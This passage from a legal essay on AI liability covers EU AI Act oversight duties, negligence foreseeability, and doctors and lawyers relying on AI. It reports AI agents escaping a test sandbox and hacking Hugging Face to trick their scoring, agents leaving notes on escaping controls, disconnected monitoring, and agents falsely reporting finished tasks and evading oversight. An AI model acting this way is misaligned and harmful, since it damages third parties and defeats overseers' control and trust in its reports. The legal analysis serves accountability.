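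*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar concern about Article 14 from the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who warns that the reviewer could become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. She also sees a risk that other safeguards will weaken as human oversight becomes more intensive.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its duties cover design and staffing as well as vigilance. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management. A developer therefore can't excuse an inaccurate triage system by saying a nurse was watching it. If the nurse had too many patients or no training, the hospital is in breach. Fines for breaking these rules also fall on developers and deployers, not on the employees who review outputs.

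This answers Fink well as far as the Act's own penalties go, but it doesn't stop a hospital from disciplining the nurse or a patient from suing over her mistake. It answers Green less well, because it depends on someone checking that the oversight works. Developers assess most Annex III systems for compliance themselves before selling them. They can also decide that a system isn't high-risk, for instance because it won't influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this exception doesn't account for automation bias, since even software meant only to support a decision can end up determining it.

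### Why a law should name the human's job

People sometimes disagree about whether oversight works because they have different jobs in mind for the human. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine. Six of them show how much the requirements vary:

- Correcting the system's errors takes time, information and skill.
- Taking over when it fails takes regular practice at working without it.
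- Justifying a decision takes enough understanding to give honest reasons for it.
- Protecting the dignity of the person affected means listening to them, even if the outcome stays the same.
- Slowing the process down requires only that the human takes time.
- Being accountable for the result is fair only if the human has real control over it.

The other three roles are standing in for human values, preserving human employment, and helping people use the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding which of these roles the human should fill, and so fail to provide what that role needs.

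Some goals of human oversight conflict. Spending ten minutes on each case works well for a reviewer who is meant to slow down a government agency that cuts off benefits too hastily, but the same pace could kill someone in an emergency department. A kind employee who listens to a rejected loan applicant may protect the applicant's dignity without catching any errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about correcting errors and taking over when a system fails. The GDPR is more about dignity and justification, since people subject to permitted automated decisions can often ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that required only "a human in the loop" would let the deployer choose whichever human role costs least, and would give courts little help in judging whether the person had done it properly.

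### Irreversible actions by AI agents

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent's legal treatment depends on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one with the same design that summarises meetings is not, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The hospital agent that misread a patient's weight would probably count as a medical device because it calculates drug doses, which would usually make it high-risk.

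Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve everything such an agent does. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing actions afterwards can be enough, unless an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case a person needs to be able to intervene in time, for example through a confirmation request or, where possible, an undo function.

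They also suggest a way to stop these requests from holding up all the agent's work. The software would track which steps depend on each other and pause only those that rely on the action awaiting approval. The hospital agent would pause the drug order and the letter that repeats the dose, but could still book the patient's transport home. After the reviewer responded, the software would recheck the paused steps against the latest information.

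Clause (c) of Article 14, about interpreting outputs correctly, arguably requires the request to show the dose, the patient's weight, and where the agent found the weight. Stopping the agent safely also takes planning, because if it halted after cancelling an old prescription but before ordering the new one, the patient would get neither drug.

Nannini and colleagues warn that telling an agent to wait for approval is not a reliable control, because it may have learned in training to evade oversight. They cite tests of working agents that reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they hadn't. The hospital should therefore set up its pharmacy software to reject any order without a person's approval, whatever instructions the agent has. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody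 can trace.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervising agents step by step is largely the wrong approach. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she saves little time, but if she only looks for patterns later, the agent may already have revealed a colleague's unpublished work. The paper proposes that she write down in advance what the agent may do, which values it should respect and when it must consult her. She would then inspect its records and improve the rules.

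Laux and co-authors argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Fixed rules with nobody available to respond would probably not satisfy that requirement, but the plan includes a person who responds when the agent reaches one of the agreed limits. The plan still depends on her anticipating the right problems, which Knight Capital failed to do, and on the agent interpreting her rules as she meant them.

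### Does breaking an oversight law prove negligence?

Whether breaking an oversight law proves negligence depends on the country. In many US states, courts treat the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the standard of care, a rule called negligence per se. Other states treat it only as evidence of negligence. English courts first ask whether Parliament intended to let individuals sue for breach of the statute. If it didn't, the injured person must prove negligence in the ordinary way, though the breach may help. German law lets people sue for the culpable breach of a statute meant to protect them.

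The statute usually has to be meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens that a law on animal disease required, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost because Parliament had required the pens to prevent infection, not drowning. Article 14 expressly aims to protect health, so a bleed on the brain after poor oversight would fit its purpose. Colorado's law would be less useful to an injured patient. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, and a court might hesitate to provide one through negligence law.

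Even if the man with the head injury could prove that the hospital broke an oversight law, he would have to show that the breach caused his injury. If the hospital had failed to train the nurse, for example, he would need evidence that a trained nurse would have moved him up in time.

A hospital could obey an oversight law and still be negligent. Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, leaves a deployer's other legal duties in place. The Act doesn't bind an English court, but under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's approach the court would have to decide how much supervision the hospital should have provided. The Act's requirements for training, authority and support could be useful evidence of what a careful hospital does.

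## Which harms must developers and deployers foresee?

Developers and deployers must foresee the general kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would anticipate, but they need not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. This helps people injured by AI agents, because an agent can cause ordinary kinds of harm through steps that surprise even its developer.

Foreseeing a harm doesn't by itself make anyone liable for it. If a hospital sorts 50,000 emergency patients a year with software that puts 2% of them in the wrong category, it can predict about 1,000 errors a year. It is negligent only if it failed to take precautions that a reasonable hospital would have taken.

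### Where foreseeability matters

Courts can consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case:

- Duty: could the defendant have foreseen harm to someone like the claimant?
- Breach: was the foreseeable risk likely and serious enough to call for more care?
- Extent of liability: was the injury of a kind that the defendant should have foreseen? English lawyers call this remoteness, and American lawyers call it proximate cause.

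In the American case *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a passenger's package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. A dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that foreseeability should limit only how far liability extends.

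American courts disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine if a defendant owed a duty of care. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, notes that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, while most states keep it there. This affects who decides whether a harm was foreseeable, because a judge rules on duty but a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. Where foreseeability is part of duty, a judge who thinks the harm was unforeseeable can end the case before a jury hears it.

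At the breach stage, courts judge the risk the defendant took, not the outcome. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless. Likewise, two hospitals that deploy the same untested triage system are equally careless, even if a patient dies at only one of them.

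### Broad and narrow descriptions of a harm

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the leading British case on how precisely a defendant must foresee harm. Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in to explore and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and an eight-year-old boy fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords still allowed his claim. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and they didn't have to foresee exactly how it would happen.

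In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid at a factory slipped into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about threw the liquid out and burned a man standing nearby. He lost in the Court of Appeal because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which anyone could have foreseen.

Both claimants suffered burns from something everyone knew could burn people. The main difference is that one court described the danger as burning and the other as splashing. How a court describes the danger can decide an AI case in the same way.

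| What happened | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital agent misreads a patient's weight | It takes pounds for kilograms at step two, then repeats the wrong dose in an order and a letter | A system that calculates doses gets one wrong |
| The triage system puts the man with the head injury near the bottom | It ignores a line about vomiting in his notes | A triage system ranks an urgent patient too low |
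| An agent breaks into another company's computers | It takes a particular series of steps for a reason nobody expected | An agent damages other people's systems |

Almost no developer could foresee the events in the middle column, but almost any developer could foresee those in the last. A description can also be too broad, like "AI may cause harm", which makes every harm foreseeable and doesn't tell a developer what to guard against. "An agent may damage other people's systems" is specific enough to give the developer a reason to restrict what the agent can access.

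Abungu notes that British courts often favour the claimant on this question when someone has been physically injured. One case Abungu cites is *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), in which a council left a rotting boat near some flats. Two boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council only had to foresee that a child might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords disagreed, because it was foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt.

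### Errors that users can't foresee

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst argues that AI creates a new foreseeability problem for the people who use it. He considers a doctor who relies on a diagnostic AI. The doctor can foresee that a wrong diagnosis may injure a patient, so the usual legal tests are easy to meet. But the doctor can't foresee which diagnoses will be wrong, and sometimes nobody finds out until the patient is injured.

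If it was reasonable for the doctor to use the AI, Selbst thinks a court has only two options. It could hold the doctor liable for every error the AI makes, which would amount to strict liability, or for none. He expects courts to prefer the second. The AI might reduce the number of injured patients, but those still injured would lose claims they could have won against a doctor who made the same mistake unaided.

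Selbst acknowledges that users can spot some errors if developers make their systems easier to interpret. He describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the records, probably because people with asthma sought help sooner and got emergency treatment. But a doctor who treated them as low-risk could kill them. The model's designers had made the link visible, and any doctor would see that it made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia with skin cancer, a doctor would not have known whether to believe it.

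Selbst's two options are most persuasive when the user has no other way to check the output. The emergency nurse can examine the man with the head injury without knowing how the software works, so a court can ask whether she should have examined him. Selbst's argument is about users, who see one case at a time, whereas a developer can test a system on thousands of cases and may find patterns in its errors that no single doctor would notice.

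Selbst was less worried that AI would cause entirely unexpected kinds of harm. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. Selbst wrote that if the program had called in a bomb threat to avoid losing, that would have been a very different surprise. He thought this was unrealistic for AI built for a single purpose, but accepted that it might become more realistic with more general and autonomous systems.

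### Is opacity the developer's choice?

Some legal scholars doubt that a reasonable person could foresee what an AI will do if even its developers can't. Abungu replies that developers are largely responsible for this unpredictability. They use complicated models because these are more accurate than simple ones, and they give agents general goals instead of specifying every action. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of that unpredictability.

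The argument relies on the idea of "abstraction choices", from a 2024 paper that Selbst co-wrote. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but doesn't consider where the beans come from. In Abungu's view, a developer who asks only for accurate outputs similarly leaves out whether anyone can understand or predict those outputs.

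Abungu proposes changes to American law for cases where a highly autonomous agent injures someone and the injured person sues its developer. The proposal has three parts:

1. Courts should keep existing rules that already make foreseeability easy to show. In Oregon, for instance, courts effectively presume it when they decide whether there was a duty.
2. Some courts, such as New York's, examine the details of each case before they recognise a duty. They should instead accept as a general rule that agents may injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals that people didn't intend).
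3. Juries should continue to decide breach and proximate cause on the facts of each case, so that a careful developer can still win.

Abungu applies this to an agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, so the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and a judge might dismiss the case. Under the proposed rule, the family would only have to show that the agent malfunctioned and the patient died. A jury would then consider whether the developer had been careful.

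The proposal would get more claims to a jury, but it wouldn't solve Selbst's problem, which mainly concerns breach. The family would still have to identify something the developer should have done differently. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating also object that people can't take precautions against harms they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that easier claims might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

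Two other scholars want courts to describe harms broadly. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil would make this change at the proximate cause stage, not the duty stage. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs only limited adjustments to deal with AI. The *Hughes* decision already supports much of what they want, at least in Britain.

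The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly concluded, according to Pinsent Masons, that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. The developer's best defence would often be that nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. The taskforce also conceded that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy. This seems to conflict with its first conclusion, but both could be true, since greater autonomy leaves fewer other people to blame but can also make the harm harder to foresee.

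According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce also considers developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general-purpose models, which people may put to unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. A company that sells triage software must therefore expect it to rank some patients wrongly, but the seller of a general chatbot may not have to expect a hospital to use it to run an emergency queue, at least until hospitals are known to do this.

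### Could developers have chosen otherwise?

Abungu's claim that developers choose opacity is most convincing for tools with one narrow purpose. A developer could build a triage system that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure, and a nurse could follow every step. Suppose this system misclassifies 4% of 50,000 patients, while an opaque one misclassifies 2%. If nurses catch 60% of the transparent system's errors but only 10% of the opaque system's, the transparent system leaves 800 errors and the opaque one leaves 900. The transparent system would then be safer, but a developer who considered only accuracy would choose the opaque one.

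The claim is weaker for AI agents. Abungu lists decision trees and sets of fixed rules among the more transparent alternatives, but nobody has used these to build an agent that can read a doctor's notes, plan a discharge and write software, so the developer must choose between an opaque agent and no agent. A court could still find it careless to release the agent, but would have to consider the benefits that people would lose without it.

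AI companies also spend a lot of money trying to understand their models. Abungu dismisses this as a secondary concern for companies that care most about performance. But these efforts have only partly succeeded, which suggests that some opacity is due to the limits of current knowledge.

Developers have much more control over autonomy. Even if they can't explain a model's outputs, they can decide which systems it can access, which actions need a person's approval, and how closely to monitor it. Drug companies similarly sell some drugs without fully knowing how they work, but they test them and limit the dose. A developer who knows that an agent is unpredictable can at least foresee that it will sometimes do something unexpected, and so has good reason to limit what it can do.

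### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how good the agents were at hacking, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the intrusion.

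The table combines dates from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) with earlier warnings described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going on the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warns of suspicious activity, but staff decide not to stop the test |
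| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI took about a week after the peak of the attack to realise that its own agents were behind it. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The two organisations concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged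 cybersecurity failures* (2026).

This is close to Selbst's example of a Go program that calls in a bomb threat. Probably nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would jointly attack another company to get a better test score. But OpenAI could foresee that agents with strong hacking skills and fewer safeguards might hack someone, which is presumably why it tried to isolate them. Under the approach in *Hughes*, the agents' strange goal and methods would not make the harm unforeseeable.

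It is harder to say whether OpenAI was careless. It had 11 days between the alert on 27 June and the start of the main attack. It later acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, but courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. A court would want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless and how burdensome it would have been to pause the test. Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the emails that warned of its trading failure. OpenAI's staff did look into the alert, which makes them seem more careful but also makes it harder to argue that they didn't know about the danger.

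State officials have accused OpenAI of ignoring other warnings. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They quoted press reports that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how to escape OpenAI's controls. They also mentioned reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. A court would need more direct evidence than press reports, and the states asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

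### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

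California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Unfair competition in California law includes unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance means interfering with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, the return of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. California could win all of this without the court deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care or breached it.

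The claims Florida made in June about ChatGPT do include negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Hugging Face could also try to sue OpenAI for negligence, but its losses were probably mostly financial, and courts protect people from financial loss less readily than from physical injury.

OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has yet tested California's allegations.

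OpenAI's reply could help it in a negligence case, because if other careful labs had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were. But the reply could also hurt it, because if every major lab has identified the danger, a reasonable lab should foresee it. As Abungu points out, American courts have also held that a whole industry's usual practice can fall below the standard of care.

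### How one incident makes the next easier to foresee

The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows how the law treats a danger that people discover only after someone is hurt. In 1947 two hospital patients were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had kept the glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too small to see. Nobody knew then that this could happen, so the patients lost their case. Lord Justice Denning said that the court must not judge a 1947 accident by what people knew in 1954, but that a hospital that made the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent.

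The Hugging Face intrusion has probably had the same effect on what AI developers should foresee. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that agents would never attack another company to cheat on a test. That argument would now be very hard to make, especially since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed, according to Axios, that their models hacked real systems during testing.

A publicised incident puts every developer on notice, but a secret one counts only against people who knew about it or should have known. If California's figures are right, OpenAI knew of at least 53 loss-of-control incidents that it hadn't made public. Those incidents could be evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen, but a smaller developer could reasonably say it had never heard of them.

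This gives companies a reason to keep quiet, because anyone who later sues them can use each disclosure as evidence. Selbst considers secrecy one of the main obstacles to negligence law adapting to AI. He also warns that the same AI may make different errors in different places, and that the technology may change before courts have learned much about it. He suggests that governments require companies to report common failures to a public collection of cases, or reward them for doing so with tax breaks or some protection from liability.

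It isn't always clear which systems an incident is a warning about. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were being tested on hacking, with fewer safeguards than usual, and the incident is weak evidence of whether a triage system will rank head injuries correctly. It is more relevant to a hospital agent that can order drugs, because that agent might also find a way around restrictions that stop it from completing its task. A hospital can't be expected to read every technical report on AI, but it could ask the developer whether the agent has ever done this.

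A deployer also learns from its own incidents. Selbst cites research at Duke University's hospitals, where staff who used an AI to detect sepsis gradually developed a sense of how to work with it. After the man with the head injury collapses, his hospital knows that its triage system can rank such patients too low. If the hospital changes nothing and the same thing happens to another patient, it cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

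## What does reasonable care require of someone who relies on AI?

Anyone who relies on an AI's output must take the precautions that a reasonable person in their position would take against foreseeable errors. If a quick check would reveal an error, reasonable care nearly always includes that check. Reasonable care is harder to define for a doctor who disagrees with a system that is more accurate than she is but gives no reasons, or for an employer whose reviewers miss most errors.

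### Lawyers who cite invented cases

AI chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have cited the invented decisions in real cases. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, addressed this problem in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). She ruled that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the government's database of legislation, before relying on them. Her ruling also covers lawyers who use research that somebody else did with AI.

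The judgment dealt with two cases. In one, a man claimed £89.4 million from a bank, and his solicitor relied on research the man had done himself, partly with AI. The court received 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who had to read the papers. In the other case, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI, and the court did not establish that she had. Either way, she could have searched for the cases on a public website.

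A year later a large law firm, Pinsent Masons, made a similar mistake, although its AI had repeatedly warned that its answers needed checking. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), the judge had asked the firm what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI, which invented the text of an insolvency rule. In the same answer, the AI recommended checking the wording on the government's legislation website, and it later added that this would take only a few minutes. The solicitor apparently never checked, and the firm sent the invented rule to the court.

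Two supervisors had approved the letter. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate, and the senior associate only glanced at the letter because the partner had already seen it. Neither knew that their colleague had used AI. Mullen had discovered the error by looking up the rule, and he thought both supervisors should have done the same. He made no final findings of fact, partly because he had no statement from the junior solicitor.

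These rulings concern lawyers' duties to the court, not claims for compensation for negligence, but they are still a good guide to what counts as careless when checking is easy. The AI's opacity made no difference, because the junior solicitor only needed to know whether the rule existed, not why the AI had invented it. Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer because someone has to read it, but lawyers had to do that before AI.

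Users who ask an AI to be careful still need to check its answers. A tax tribunal suggested that users could reduce the danger by telling the AI not to answer if it wasn't sure, but Sharp doubted that this would help much. In the Pinsent Masons case, the junior solicitor asked the AI a second time for the exact wording, and it repeated the invented text.

Solicitors can't blame junior staff for false citations, according to an Upper Tribunal ruling described in the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*. Lawyers starting a judicial review claim in that tribunal must now sign a statement on the claim form that the cases they cite exist.

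### The professional standard of care

Courts compare professionals with an ordinary skilled member of their profession. For doctors, English courts use a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these were necessary, and he lost his case. Under the test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

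In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that professional opinion supporting a doctor's conduct must have a logical basis. A doctor therefore can't escape liability just by showing that colleagues follow the same practice.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as a case where judges used *Bolitho* to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology. A man hit his head in a fall and was still unwell after the hospital discharged him. His family doctor visited but did not send him back for tests, and a bleed inside his skull left him partly paralysed. An expert witness supported the doctor's decision, but the courts found it negligent because even a small risk of something so serious justified sending him back.

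The same reasoning could apply to the nurse who leaves the man with the head injury near the bottom of the queue. Finding other nurses who never question the software wouldn't help her much, unless they had a logical reason not to. "The system is usually right" might be a good reason for most patients, but a poor one for a patient whose notes record vomiting after a blow to the head.

### Using AI badly and failing to use it

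The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce regards AI as a tool like any other, so a professional can be negligent either by misusing it or by not using it. It says that what counts as reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* and Mills & Reeve list ways in which the taskforce thinks professionals could misuse AI:

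- choosing a system without investigating it properly, particularly if it is new or its provider is untested
- not making sure that someone has tested it enough for the task
- not understanding its limitations, or being unable to explain to clients in broad terms how it works
- entering a client's confidential information into an insecure system
- failing to oversee its outputs, which may include looking for errors and biases

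Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples of negligent failure to use AI. A radiologist doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours. An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a huge number of similar transactions. A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

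The auditor's example is the most convincing because no person could examine every transaction, so without AI most would go unexamined. The radiologist can look at every scan. *Bolam* should protect a radiologist who works without the software as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same and has logical reasons for doing so. That protection will weaken as more hospitals adopt the software and their results become known. Browne Jacobson notes the taskforce's view that new tools can change what people expect of a competent professional.

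Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) acknowledges an apparent tension. A radiologist may have to use an AI because it is better than she is at finding tumours, yet she must also oversee it. These requirements are compatible if she must run the software but need not accept its answer. She might have to run every scan through the AI and re-examine anything it flags, but she could still conclude that it was wrong.

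The law firm Clyde & Co expects that someone who reasonably relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong will argue that they breached no duty, so the claim against them should fail. For doctors who consult chatbots, the firm recommends recording why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. This record would help a careful doctor, but writing one for every trivial question would take time away from patients.

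### When a doctor disagrees with a more accurate AI

Suppose an AI flags a spot on a scan as probable cancer, and a doctor thinks it is harmless. In trials, the AI was right more often than doctors were, but it can't explain why it flagged this spot. If the doctor rejects the AI's finding and the patient does have cancer, was the doctor negligent?

Berz argues that a doctor who doesn't defer to an AI is not negligent merely because the AI is more accurate on average. Berz had already made the core of this argument in 2024, in *From Optional to Obligatory* on Oxford Law Blogs. A court has to decide what was reasonable for a particular doctor to do for a particular patient. To defer sensibly, the doctor would need to know how likely the AI is to be wrong about that patient and whether it is better than she is, and she may know neither.

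An AI can make fewer errors than doctors on average and still make more errors for some patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 8% of 10,000 patients, with the same error rate for every kind of patient. The AI misdiagnoses 4% of the 9,500 patients who resemble those in its training data, but 20% of the other 500.

| | Doctors' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 patients like those in the training data | 760 | 380 |
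| 500 other patients | 40 | 100 |
| All 10,000 patients | 800 | 480 |

The AI makes far fewer errors overall, but a doctor treating one of the 500 patients would do better to trust her own judgment. She can know this only if someone has measured the AI's results for patients like hers. Berz also objects that a general duty to defer to the AI would be unfair, because it would improve average results but worsen them for these patients, who may belong to ethnic minorities or have rare conditions.

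An accuracy figure also does not show how far to trust a particular result. Berz gives the example of a mammogram for a woman with no symptoms, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 89, so a woman with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor who doubts a positive result from a good test will therefore often be right, but may still need to investigate it.

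Berz's point about the individual doctor is less persuasive. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform an outstanding one, but most doctors don't know their own error rates, and many who think they are above average are not. Courts also measure doctors against an ordinary competent colleague, partly to avoid assessing each defendant's personal ability. It would be odd to let a doctor reject good advice merely because she might be exceptional.

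Doctors already rely on averages when they prescribe drugs, since a trial can't show that a drug will help a particular patient. Berz replies that drug trials have to meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while the testing of medical AI does not yet offer the same assurance. This is a good reply for now, but it will weaken as testing improves.

Berz accepts that a duty to use or follow AI could arise in future. Regulators would have to approve the system, and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments for the National Health Service, would have to endorse it. Doctors would need to know what data the developer used and where the system performs badly. A doctor would have to follow a particular output only if she could also understand, in medical terms, why the AI produced it. If these conditions were met, a doctor who departed from the AI's advice would have to justify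 doing so with more than general unease, for example by showing that the patient was unlike those for whom the developer had designed the system.

The requirement for an explanation is the most doubtful of these. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, and they may not describe how the AI reached its output. If good trials showed that patients did better when doctors followed a system that gave no explanations, the lack of an explanation would be a weak reason to ignore the system.

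A doctor can also be negligent for following AI. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a system finds no sign of a brain tumour, when the patient does have a tumour. If NICE had recommended the system, relying on it would usually be reasonable. It might not be if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour, or if nobody had tested the system on that kind of patient. When an error could be fatal and the reason for the AI's output is not discernible, Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further. If an examination or a laboratory test then confirms the output, the doctor can rely on it however opaque the system is.

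Further investigation is often the best response to a disagreement with an AI too. Berz suggests that hospitals could automatically refer serious disagreements to a second doctor. That would take time, and the second doctor might have the same blind spots as the first, but the first doctor wouldn't have to choose between her own opinion and the AI's without more evidence.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

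In the United States, juries decide many medical negligence cases, and experiments suggest that jurors may judge doctors who reject AI advice more harshly than Berz does. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that an AI had found it.

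When the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 56% when there was no AI. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 65%. When the AI had missed the condition too, the radiologist fared only slightly better than with no AI, as about 50% still sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 64% over the cancer. Participants tended to be more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong. That is sensible, because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss some alerts from an AI that raises many false alarms.

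In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not clearly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose over one who accepted it.

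These participants read short scenarios alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, and in England a judge would normally decide the case without a jury. But if real jurors react similarly, an American doctor who thinks an AI is wrong has a reason to follow it anyway. Her hospital would then lose much of the benefit of having her check it.

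### The Hand formula

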